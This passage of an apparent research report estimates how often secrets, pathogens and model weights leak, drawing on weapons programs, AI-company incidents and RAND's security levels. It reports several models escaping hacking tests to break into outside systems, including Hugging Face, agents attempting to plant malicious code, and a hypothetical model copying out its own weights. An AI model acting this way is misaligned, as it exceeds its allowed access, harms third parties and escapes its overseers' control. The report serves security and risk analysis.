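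Bloomberg revealed this two weeks later, after members of the group had shown its reporters screenshots and a live demonstration. An employee of an Anthropic contractor appears to have helped (The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026)). The group said it was only curious. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor and had no evidence of any effect on its core systems. This wording suggests that Anthropic learned of the access from Bloomberg, although the group had been using the model regularly for two weeks.

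The access counts as confirmed because of the live demonstration. The contractor's part counts as probable because Anthropic's mention of a vendor supports what Bloomberg's sources said. The weights were not taken, so Anthropic could end the access once it knew about it, which is impossible with a leaked copy. But the group could keep anything the model had already produced for it.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, said the leak was "bound to happen". He estimated that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). He also said that if a random chat group had got in, China must have done so already, but he offered no evidence for this.

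His point about numbers is stronger, and it can be checked against the rates from earlier secrets. If 5,000 people had access, Grimes's value of about 4 exposures per million person-years would mean one exposure about every fifty years. The Manhattan Project's rate of 4 leaks per thousand person-years would mean a leak about every 18 days. The Mythos case fits the second rate much better. Most people see letting a friend use a restricted program as a small offense, more like the careless talk at the Manhattan Project than like exposing a state secret.

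### Intrusions and an accidental disclosure

Early in 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work, and stole details about the design of the company's technology. The intruder does not seem to have reached training data, algorithms, results or customer data. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but not the public, which learned of the breach from The New York Times in 2024, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). The breach counts as probable because the newspaper relied on two people who knew about it and OpenAI had not confirmed it when ITPro wrote.

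This is the AI case most like the weapons programs, because the organization knew about the breach and said nothing. The breach might still be secret if sources had not told the newspaper about it.

Researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, used AI agents to break into Anthropic's business systems in October 2026. According to an eSecurity Planet report that month, the researchers said the agents took less than 12 hours, got in through another company's software, and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the intrusion had not exposed model weights, source code or conversations. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty program. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

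The intrusion is confirmed, but people disagree about how much it matters. Access to the payroll does not imply access to the weights, which a developer can keep on separate systems. However, internal messages are one place where algorithmic insights accumulate, and a hostile intelligence service that got in the same way would not have announced it.

In March 2026 Anthropic also accidentally exposed details of an unreleased model, Mythos, and plans for an invitation-only event for chief executives by leaving them in an unsecured data store. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, reported the lapse on 26 March, twelve days before Anthropic announced the model.

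### Models acting outside their tests

In July 2026 several OpenAI models, including an internal research prototype, escaped from a closed test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the test's answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI (2026) says it has since deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. The day before announcing the breach, OpenAI described a separate incident in which a pre-release model left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)).

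OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into other organizations' systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic later put the total at four. All four happened in tests that the same partner had built. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty configuration had connected them to the real internet.

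In August Meta reported that one of its models had entered an unnamed company's systems and made changes there (Mehammer 2026, *Enda en KI-modell hacket utenfor testmiljøet*, "Yet another AI model hacked outside the test environment").

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar incident. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems on 28 July. The institute then identified 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, but the institute knows of no real-world harm (Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*).

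All of these incidents count as releases because the models acted on outside computers without permission, and they are confirmed because the organizations responsible reported them. Nobody has reported a model copying out its own weights.

The causes differed. OpenAI's models found a way through a barrier that was working as intended. In Anthropic's tests, the barrier was missing because of a mistake, like the filter at Sverdlovsk. The UK institute had given the agents internet access on purpose. A better configuration would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents but would not have been enough at OpenAI.

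The earliest incident in Anthropic's review had gone unnoticed for about three months, and Anthropic found it only because a competitor's incident prompted a search. Developers that have not searched their test records may have had similar incidents without knowing it.

### A rate per developer-year

The rate of leaks depends on which developers are counted. A reasonable list of those near the frontier from 2023 to 2026 is Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. These eight developers over four years make 32 developer-years. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks are two events in that time, so the rate is 2/32, or about 6 percent per developer per year. If leaks follow a Poisson process at this rate, a single developer has a 46 percent chance of at least one leak in ten years, and there is a 39 percent chance each year that at least one of the eight has a leak.

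Updating the count to early December 2026, a few weeks short of four full years, barely changes the result. The total becomes 31.4 developer-years and the rate 6.4 percent. Three of the eight companies started during 2023, so the true total is slightly lower. There has been no further lasting leak of this kind since January 2024. At 6 percent per developer-year, eight developers would go that long without one about a quarter of the time, so security may have improved or the developers may have been lucky.

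The estimate is fragile mainly because it rests on two events, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.8 to 23 percent a year. It also depends on which cases are counted. Leaving out the Mistral leak, on the grounds that the model was old and the model it was built on was already public, halves the rate. Adding the early leak of Llama 3.1 raises it by half.

The list of developers is also open to dispute. In their accusations of distillation, the American agencies name four companies that are not among the eight. Adding them brings the total to 48 developer-years and lowers the rate to about 4 percent. But several Chinese developers publish the weights of most of their models, and published weights cannot leak, so counting those developers' years understates how often leaks happen at developers that keep their weights secret. Dropping Alibaba and DeepSeek from the original eight raises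 the rate to 8 percent.

| Leaks counted | Developer-years | Leaks per 100 developer-years | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA only | 32 | 3.1 | 27% |
| LLaMA and Mistral | 32 | 6.3 | 46% |
| The same, plus Llama 3.1 | 32 | 9.4 | 61% |
| LLaMA and Mistral, with four more Chinese developers | 48 | 4.2 | 34% |
| LLaMA and Mistral, without Alibaba and DeepSeek | 24 | 8.3 | 57% |
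| None, at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI only | 12 | 0, but possibly up to 25 | 0, but possibly up to 92% |

The last row may be the most relevant to a project that does not share its weights. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not give the weights of their best models to customers or researchers, and none of them has had a known leak of those weights. Twelve developer-years are too few to show that this policy works, though. Even if these three leaked at the same 6 percent rate as the other developers, there would be a 47 percent chance of no leaks among them in four years.

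The two known leaks are also weak evidence about theft by states. Both became public at once because somebody posted the files, so the count of such leaks needs no correction for undetected cases. A quiet theft, however, may never become known. With no confirmed theft in 32 developer-years, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 9 percent a year if every theft becomes known, and about 37 percent if only one in four does. The record is therefore compatible with no thefts or with several.

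The same 32 developer-years give rates for the other kinds of event that are at least as uncertain. Ding's diversion is the only confirmed one by an employee, which gives a rate of 3 percent a year per developer, although the uploads began in 2022. The two intrusions give 6 percent, but OpenAI's silence about the first suggests that others have stayed secret.

Developers have reported at least seven incidents in which their models acted on outside systems, an average of 0.22 per developer per year. That average is misleading because all seven happened in 2026, when the rate was almost one per developer. Neither figure is a sound basis for a forecast, because models able to do such things are new and all seven reports came from three companies.

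The table includes the UK institute's test, which is outside the rates because the institute does not develop frontier models.

| Date | Organization | What got out | Kind and grade | Harm | How it became known | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Google | Documents on AI chips and data-center software | Diversion by an employee; confirmed | Trade secrets taken, no weights | Indictment, 2024 | 22 months after the first uploads |
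| 2023 | OpenAI | Design details from a staff forum | Theft by an outsider; probable | No weights or algorithms taken | Press report, 2024 | More than a year |
| 2023 | Meta | LLaMA weights | Diversion, probably by an approved recipient; leak confirmed | Permanent loss of control | Link on a message board | None |
| 2024 | Mistral | Weights of an older model | Diversion by a customer's employee; confirmed | Permanent loss of control | Files on a message board, then the chief executive's statement | Days |
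| 2024 | Meta | Llama 3.1 405B weights | Release by mistake; alleged | Short head start before publication | Files online | None |
| 2024–26 | Several American developers | Models' answers, used to train rival models | Distillation; probable | Some capability copied, amount unknown | Companies' and agencies' statements, 2026 | More than a year |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Details of an unreleased model | Accidental disclosure; confirmed | None known | Fortune | Unknown |
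| April 2026 | Anthropic | Use of the restricted Mythos model | Use without theft; access confirmed, contractor's part probable | None known | Bloomberg | 2 weeks |
| From April 2026 | Anthropic | Models acting on outside systems, four incidents | Release; confirmed | Break-ins at other organizations | Anthropic's own review | Up to about 3 months |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Models acting on outside systems, two incidents | Release; confirmed | Break-in at Hugging Face | Statements by Hugging Face and OpenAI | Days to weeks |
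| July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Models acting on outside systems, 19 actions | Release; confirmed | None known | The institute's own report | Within about 3 months |
| 2026 | Meta | Model acting on outside systems | Release; confirmed | Changes to a company's internal systems | Meta's statement, August | Unknown |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Possibly recorded conversations | Attempted diversion; device confirmed, culprit alleged | None known | Criminal complaint | 2 weeks |
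| October 2026 | Anthropic | Customers' contact and account details | Intrusion by outside researchers; confirmed | Limited exposure, no weights | Cathedral's announcement | Unknown |

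## Carrying the rates over to a state-run AI project

Nearly all the known leaks, thefts and escapes in AI happened at private companies, because they build nearly all of the most capable models. As of December 2026, no government has announced a frontier AI project under its direct control. Any estimate for such a project therefore has to draw on weapons programs, which were secret and state-run, and on AI companies, which also have model weights to protect.

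### How far states run frontier AI

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the government might try to set one up by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to reserve the computing power needed for frontier training. Companies could then no longer train frontier models outside the project, even if the government did not formally nationalize them. Experts dispute whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts.

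The government has since taken a much smaller step. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force named after superintelligence, or AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026), and its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump had met the heads of the largest AI companies before the announcement (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The task force will consult those companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay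 Clayton*, 2026). As described, it is a coordinating body rather than a laboratory, although the choice of an intelligence chief to help lead it suggests that the White House sees frontier AI partly as a security matter.

There is less public evidence about China. Its best models come from companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) says the Chinese government has announced infrastructure investment worth roughly a quarter of a trillion dollars after adjusting for price differences. It suggests this could be the first move toward a nationally coordinated push for superintelligence. But a government that only wanted economic growth might build the same data centers, so the spending is weak evidence of a state-run project.

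Either country could have a secret project. Satellites can easily spot a large data center, but they cannot show who directs the work inside. Biopreparat hid its weapons work from Western governments for about fifteen years.

### What changes between a pathogen and a model

None of the four confirmed or probable biological releases involved an attempt to take anything out. Model weights usually leave because someone copies them, as someone did on purpose in the LLaMA and Mistral leaks. The Soviet program's rate of 4.3 releases per 100 program-years is therefore a poor guide to the loss of weights, and rates of diversion and espionage are better.

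Models that act as agents could weaken this distinction. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a powerful enough model might copy out its own weights even before it finishes training, though no known model has done so. This would resemble a pathogen release, since it would involve no thief and a missing barrier might be enough to cause it.

A copy of the weights is also perfect and permanent, so the first theft causes most of the damage, and an estimate should measure the chance of at least one theft. For biological programs, the expected number of releases matters because each release causes separate harm. The damage from stolen weights fades as the model ages. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that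 pace, matching a two-year-old model takes about an eighth of the original computing power, so a rival has less need to steal it.

Thefts of model weights are probably harder to detect than biological releases. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. One half is a reasonable detection probability for biological releases. One quarter or less seems more likely for theft by a capable state, but that is a judgment, since nobody can count the undetected cases.

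The thief also needs computing power. A group with a few chips could run a few copies of a stolen model, while a state with large data centers could run thousands and set them to work on AI research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that theft by a rival superpower may still be less dangerous than public release of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction, because terrorists are more likely than a superpower to use it for that.

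Far fewer people need the weights than needed the pathogens in a weapons program, but RAND's experts disagreed about how far to cut access. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible.

The Manhattan Project's record shows how much the number of people with access matters. Fewer than one in a thousand of its employees was a spy. Taking one in a thousand over three years as a ceiling gives one spy per 3,000 person-years. At that rate, a group of 30 people with access would include a new spy about once a century, and a group of 1,000 about once every three years. The true rate for the small group would be higher, because foreign services concentrate on the people who know most. The spies Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, for example, both worked at the bomb laboratory.

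The largest difference is that a rival state wants to steal the weights. A filter would have prevented the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, but a foreign service that fails once can try again, choose the weakest point, and wait until the model is most valuable. If a rival mounted five independent operations a year and each had a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent. Thefts would also tend to cluster around important models, so the constant rate assumed in a Poisson process would only be an average.

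### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report describes what it would take to protect model weights from different attackers. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and 6 government information security specialists. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories that range from stolen passwords to bribery and military seizure of a building, and found evidence that the vast majority had been used in practice. The experts then scored how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, assuming the target was an average technology company with ordinary security.

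| Security level | Attackers it should stop | People and time per operation | Budget per operation, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence agencies in their ordinary operations | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million |
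| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion |

The headcount and budget in the SL3 row are for the outside groups. An insider has far fewer resources but already has access. SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL3 requires two independent layers of defense, SL4 four and SL5 eight. At SL5, weights not in everyday use stay on a network with no outside connection. The report concluded in 2024 that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Eight of the 38 methods are probably feasible only for state-level attackers, so a company that has prepared for criminals may not have considered them.

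The definitions give no probability that a defense will hold. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of its attackers. The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the highest levels. Some thought SL3's measures would be enough against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Any estimate of the probability that an SL5 defense will hold is therefore a judgment.

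Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic insights. They consulted 20 experts, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and listed 44 ways to obtain an insight. Six were new, including approaching former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts worried most about people. Staff can give away an insight in a casual conversation or a conference talk, and even amateurs can exploit former employees and badly configured systems.

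Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, whereas a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterward. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who stole this technique before its publication would have had no model to run, but with enough chips, data and engineers could have made all their later models more useful.

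The same researchers define five insight levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. A developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. The main defense is compartmentalization, which means letting each person see only part of the work. At ISL2 this is an informal habit of sharing only with the teams that need to know. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This seriously hinders AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

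Estimates of developers' current security are vague. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the lower-level measures, and that developers could probably begin on ISL3 today. Harris and Harris wrote in 2025 that most American laboratories had improved their security somewhat since early 2024, but not enough to keep ahead of Chinese operations.

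The incidents of 2026 are mixed evidence about security. OpenAI quickly found a hidden recorder, but outsiders used Anthropic's restricted Mythos model for two weeks. The leading developers probably meet most of SL2 and part of SL3, though this too is a judgment.

### Would a government project be safer?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for a government project in a widely read manifesto in June 2024. He argued that only a government can vet staff intensively, threaten leakers with prison and draw on agencies that know how foreign states spy. One security specialist had told him that if stealing the weights were China's top priority, even a crash effort by private companies would probably not stop it, and that only something like a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10 percent. OpenAI had recently fired Aschenbrenner, allegedly for leaking sensitive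 information. Harris and Harris note that he had earlier criticized the company's security in an internal memo.

RAND's conclusion about SL5 partly supports him, because some of the measures probably require government help. A single project would also reduce the number of targets, since a leak in a given year is much more likely among eight developers than at one. But a rival could concentrate on the single project, which would hold the best ideas of all eight. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no side on whether the government should centralize AI development, warns that an insufficiently secure project might be worse for national security than leaving things as they are.

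History does not suggest that government control is enough to prevent leaks. The Manhattan Project had most of the powers that Aschenbrenner lists, but Fuchs and Hall still gave its bomb design to Soviet intelligence out of conviction.

Harris and Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year and concluded that all the leading American AI laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (infiltrated by the Chinese Communist Party). In an earlier investigation, which ended in early 2024, insiders told them that state actors were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher said people at their laboratory joked that it was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of all the spying.

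By the grades used for weapons programs, the thefts are only alleged. The informants are anonymous, and Harris and Harris do not name a stolen model or show how anyone knew of the theft. The public cases they cite include a Google engineer's theft of trade secrets and a phishing attempt against OpenAI's staff, but no theft of model weights. Their broader claim that Chinese intelligence has some access to the laboratories is more plausible, since it requires only one recruited employee or compromised account.

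If they are right, creating a state project would not by itself solve the problem, because it would presumably hire many of the same people and start from the same code. Harris and Harris add that it would inherit Chinese-made data center components, which could contain hidden means of surveillance or sabotage, and that replacing those suppliers would take years. They recommend a new data center with security built in from the start.

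Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think protecting an AI project from a superpower is implausible, whoever runs it. They estimate that Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and that many other researchers would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing these researchers would send talent abroad, and the remaining staff would have to move somewhere isolated. The rival superpower might also sabotage or attack a fortified project for fear of what the project was about to produce. The three propose security strong enough to stop terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but accept that a superpower may get through.

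Staffing is an obstacle. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* reports that a standard government background check can take months or years, and that by some measures nearly half of top AI researchers come from China. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, said that if the government told engineers to live in rural North Dakota, they would join a startup instead. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, replied that SL5 measures would apply only to small groups working directly on the frontier models. His reply answers much of the staffing objection for weights, but less of it for insights, which many more people need to know.

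Nevo also said that there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure nobody can extract its weights. A state project might have an advantage because it could keep its models off the internet, while a company has to serve customers. It would lose that advantage if the government wanted many agencies to use the models.

Many of these arguments rely on the comparison with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. Critics of the analogy point out that a nuclear weapon is one kind of military device, while AI is a general-purpose technology that private companies develop. AI is also digital and hard to detect, its future course is uncertain, and experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz answers that the comparison can still be useful where the two differ, because it can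 show why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

The analogy is most misleading for estimating the theft of model weights. Soviet engineers with a stolen bomb design still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, but stolen weights are the finished product and need only computers to run. The analogy works better for insights, which a spy can carry in memory as Fuchs carried physics. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied the Manhattan Project and concluded that key ideas would leak from an AI project even with security like that of Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory, which would keep rival teams close behind.

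### Adding the rates together

The estimate below covers one event, the loss of a complete copy of the weights of the project's best model. This could happen by accident, through an insider acting alone, or through theft by a foreign state. An employee whom a foreign service has recruited counts here as state theft, although the earlier counts treat such a case as diversion, because a standard for resisting a state has to cover all of its methods. If the three kinds of loss are independent and each follows a Poisson process, their rates add up, and the chance of at least one loss in *t* years is

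1 − e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)*t*),

where λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ are the yearly rates for accident, insider and state theft.

The rate for state theft is based on a proposed standard that a project facing a hostile superpower should have an 80 to 90 percent chance of keeping its weights for two years against a top-priority effort to steal them. The chance of theft in a single year is then 5 percent (1 − √0.9) at the upper end of the standard and 11 percent (1 − √0.8) at the lower end. As rates, these are 5.3 and 11.2 thefts per 100 project-years. They describe what a project would have to achieve, and there is no evidence that any project has achieved it.

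| Kind of loss | Evidence | Judgment | Rate per 100 project-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 1.7 releases per 100 program-years in eight states' biological programs; no confirmed accidental loss of secret weights in 32 developer-years | Weights rarely leave unless someone copies them, so the rate is lower than for pathogens | 1 |
| Insider acting alone | One Google engineer took documents, or 3.1 cases per 100 developer-years; no known leak of weights in 12 developer-years at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | About a third of such insiders could reach and copy the full file | 1 |
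| State theft | No confirmed theft in 32 developer-years, but thefts are hard to detect | A rival tries throughout, and the project just meets the standard | 5.3 to 11.2 |

The next table gives the combined results. Its last row describes a project with an even chance of going two years without a theft of its weights, or a rate of about 35 thefts per 100 project-years.

| Situation | Total rate per 100 project-years | Chance of loss in one year | In two years | In ten years |
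|---|---|---|---|---|
| No state tries | 2 | 2% | 4% | 18% |
| 90% chance of resisting a state for two years | 7.3 | 7% | 14% | 52% |
| 80% chance | 13.2 | 12% | 23% | 73% |
| 50% chance | 36.7 | 31% | 52% | 97% |

State theft accounts for most of the risk whenever a capable rival is trying. Tripling both of the other rates would raise the two-year chance in the second row only from 14 to 20 percent. Whether the project can resist a state matters much more than whether the accident rate is 1 or 3 per 100 years, but it is also the question with the least evidence.

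The two-year column is the most useful for a single model, since a stolen model loses value as others catch up. The ten-year column applies to a project that keeps producing models worth stealing and never improves its security. Even a project that met the stricter standard throughout would be slightly more likely than not to have a model stolen in that time.

To meet the standard, an AI project would have to do roughly six to thirteen times better than the Manhattan Project, which lost the design of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence at least twice in about three years, a rate of 67 per 100 program-years. This comparison overstates the difficulty, because the Manhattan Project is famous partly for its spies and a bomb design is easier to carry out than a file of many terabytes. With only two events, the 95 percent interval runs from about 8 to 240 per 100 program-years, so the Manhattan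 Project's true rate may have met the standard.

A project could not show from its own record that it met the standard. Even if it detected every theft, it would need about 27 years without one to rule out a rate above 11.2 per 100 years with 95 percent confidence, and 57 years to rule out a rate above 5.3. Officials would have to rely on expert opinion and on tests in which friendly teams try to steal the weights.

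Two of the assumptions could be badly wrong. If Harris and Harris's informants were right that states were regularly stealing weights in the early 2020s, the true rate at companies was probably above 100 per 100 developer-years, and a state project with similar security would probably lose its weights within a year or two. The first row would be closer to the truth if no rival made the weights a top priority, but that seems unlikely for a project that a government had publicly compared to the Manhattan Project.

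Algorithmic insights would leak much faster than weights. At the Manhattan Project's rate of four leaks per thousand person-years, a project with 2,000 staff would have about eight leaks of classified information a year. Most would be harmless, like the sermons about uranium, but one good idea can save a rival months of work. A government should expect the project's main ideas to reach a determined rival within a few years, even if the weights stayed safe.

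## Which safeguards made a difference

Officials running a state AI project would have to choose most safeguards by analogy, since few have a track record. The best record of any safeguard in a secret program comes from Fort Detrick, where doctors logged staff infections for all 26 years of the American biological weapons program. The laboratories there introduced protective measures at different dates, so researchers can compare infections before and after each one.

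### Cabinets and vaccines at Fort Detrick

Rusnak and colleagues, who reviewed Fort Detrick's records in 2004, had unusually good data. According to the National Research Council's *Protecting the Frontline in Biodefense Research* (2011), Fort Detrick gave its employees yearly medical examinations and tested their blood, which also revealed infections without symptoms. Its doctors treated every infection as laboratory-acquired until proven otherwise, and they recorded more than 400 infections.

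In about 1950 the laboratories began using safety cabinets, which are enclosed workbenches where moving air carries microbes away from the worker and into a filter or incinerator. Effective vaccines came later, one disease at a time. The table combines figures from Rusnak and colleagues with counts by decade from the National Research Council's 2010 review of the site. Tularemia, Q fever and brucellosis are bacterial diseases that people usually catch from animals, and Venezuelan equine encephalitis is a viral infection that can attack the brain.

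| Disease | 1940s, before cabinets | With cabinets, before an effective vaccine | With an effective vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 27 cases | 2 skin cases in 1948–52, and a fatal lung infection in 1951 | 3 cases in 1952–69 |
| Glanders | 7 cases | None in 1950–69 | No vaccine |
| Brucellosis | 51 cases | 43 cases in the 1950s, 1 in the 1960s | No effective vaccine |
| Tularemia | 43 cases | 15 a year in 1953–59 | 1 a year after 1959 |
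| Venezuelan equine encephalitis | No yearly figures | 1.9 a year in 1950–62 | 0.6 a year in 1963–69 |
| Q fever | No yearly figures | 3.4 a year in 1950–65 | None in 1966–69 |

Anthrax infections fell before the laboratories had safety cabinets or a good vaccine. Workers caught 23 skin infections in 1944 and 1945. After 1946 they wore long-sleeved gowns and taped their gloves, and skin infections nearly stopped. Rusnak and colleagues concluded that protective clothing and training alone had prevented most infections with anthrax, glanders and plague, which usually take a larger dose to cause disease. Workers kept catching tularemia, Q fever and Venezuelan equine encephalitis, which take a much smaller dose, even in laboratories that had cabinets.

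The timing of the declines is good evidence that the vaccines worked. Tularemia fell as soon as a live vaccine arrived in 1959, but Q fever continued at about four cases a year until its own vaccine came in 1965. Better equipment or training should have reduced both diseases at the same time. There were no cases of Q fever in the four years after its vaccine arrived, compared with about 14 expected at the old rate. A smaller workforce does not explain the fall in tularemia, because the rate of the severe form dropped from 5.7 to 0.27 per 1,000 employees at risk. Workers had received an earlier tularemia vaccine since 1945, but it eased their symptoms without preventing infection.

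The evidence on Venezuelan equine encephalitis is weaker because the counts differ. Another paper by Rusnak's team lists 39 cases in the 13 years before the vaccine, or three a year. Cases declined by either count.

Vogel's history of the program, *The Mighty Microbe Can Go to War* (2021), gives more credit to cabinets. Vogel notes that Fort Detrick had only 62 of them in 1953, and that only a few buildings had airtight ones. Even a simple ventilated cabinet cost $1,000 to $3,000 to buy and install in 1961, when an American microbiologist earned about $7,000 a year. Arnold Wedum, who ran the safety program, wrote in 1960 that putting airtight cabinets everywhere would take too much money from research. In Vogel's account, infections began to fall only in the 1960s, when the laboratories had enough airtight cabinets to keep workers and microbes apart.

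Brucellosis supports Vogel's view. Cases fell from 43 in the 1950s to one in the 1960s. No vaccine against it worked, but by the 1960s the rules confined all work with it to airtight cabinets. In *Laboratory-acquired Infections Beyond Bioterrorism*, however, Baron, a clinical microbiologist at Stanford, concludes from the same records that infections fell only when workers got an effective vaccine or the laboratory cut back its work on a disease. If Fort Detrick did less work on brucellosis in the 1960s, cases would have fallen anyway, so the counts alone don't show whether the cabinets made the difference. The National Research Council's 2011 report attributes the cabinets' limited protection mainly to users who did not keep up their technique. Most likely, vaccines ended tularemia and Q fever as regular hazards, airtight cabinets helped against brucellosis, and the early ventilated cabinets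 did little.

Containment may work better now than it did in the 1950s. *Assessing the evidence for effective biosafety risk management in Coxiella burnetii research*, a review of Q fever safety, cites a catalog that lists no laboratory infections with the disease between 2001 and 2021, although the army had stopped vaccinating workers at outside laboratories in 1999. This is weak evidence, because such catalogs miss many infections.

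Fort Detrick's later record shows several measures working together. USAMRIID, the army's institute for infectious diseases there, reported five confirmed infections among 234 people evaluated for possible exposure or illness in the 14 years to 2002. All five recovered. *Experience in the medical management of potential laboratory exposures* (2004) adds that doctors gave antibiotics after 41 of 46 moderate- or high-risk exposures to bacteria. A vaccinated researcher who caught Q fever while working at a leaking cabinet had only mild symptoms. Doctors gave antibiotics mainly after exposures that looked risky, and most of the people exposed had also been vaccinated where a vaccine existed, so the record cannot show how much each measure contributed.

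### Safeguards against releases and theft

For other safeguards there is no before-and-after record, only individual cases.

Fort Detrick protected the neighboring town of Frederick mainly by keeping air flowing inward and filtering or burning what came out. The National Research Council's 2010 review found no reported infection in the community from work at the site. Barriers of this kind clearly matter, since one missing filter at Sverdlovsk led to at least 66 deaths. But Fort Detrick's clean record does not establish that its own barriers always held, because small leaks could have gone unnoticed. Vogel reports that safety staff tested the sewage system in the late 1940s and found that it did not reliably kill bacterial spores.

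How well barriers work also depends on how busy the staff are. After the anthrax letters of 2001, USAMRIID received a large number of samples to test. An internal army review, described in an Associated Press report in the Washington Times (2006), concluded that spores had probably contaminated areas outside the containment laboratories several times while workers struggled to keep up. Nobody became infected. The army acknowledged one release in April 2002 and tightened its procedures, but the public learned about the rest four years later, when a local newspaper obtained the review.

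Remote sites did more to limit the harm from releases than to prevent them. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk would have killed fewer people if the plant had been in a desert. But the smallpox at Aralsk probably came from an island test site that a ship had approached, and the nerve agent from Dugway crossed 27 miles of desert. American and Canadian officials trusted distance enough to ban research on rinderpest, a cattle plague, from the mainland, so the wartime weapons program had to do that work on an island.

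Vaccination and quarantine stopped the Aralsk outbreak at ten cases. The evidence that they worked is strong because smallpox would otherwise have kept spreading, although many residents already had some protection from earlier vaccinations. At Sverdlovsk, clinics began vaccinating after people had breathed in the spores. Vaccination may still have helped some of them, since one victim fell ill about six weeks after the release, but nobody has measured the effect.

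Staff vetting is hard to judge because nobody knows how many spies or thieves it turned away. Its failures include Klaus Fuchs, Ted Hall, Vladimir Pasechnik and probably Bruce Ivins. Since 2003 every new employee at USAMRIID has gone through about ten weeks of interviews, record checks and psychological assessment, followed by continued monitoring. The National Research Council's committee thought the program was robust but acknowledged that no program could stop every determined insider.

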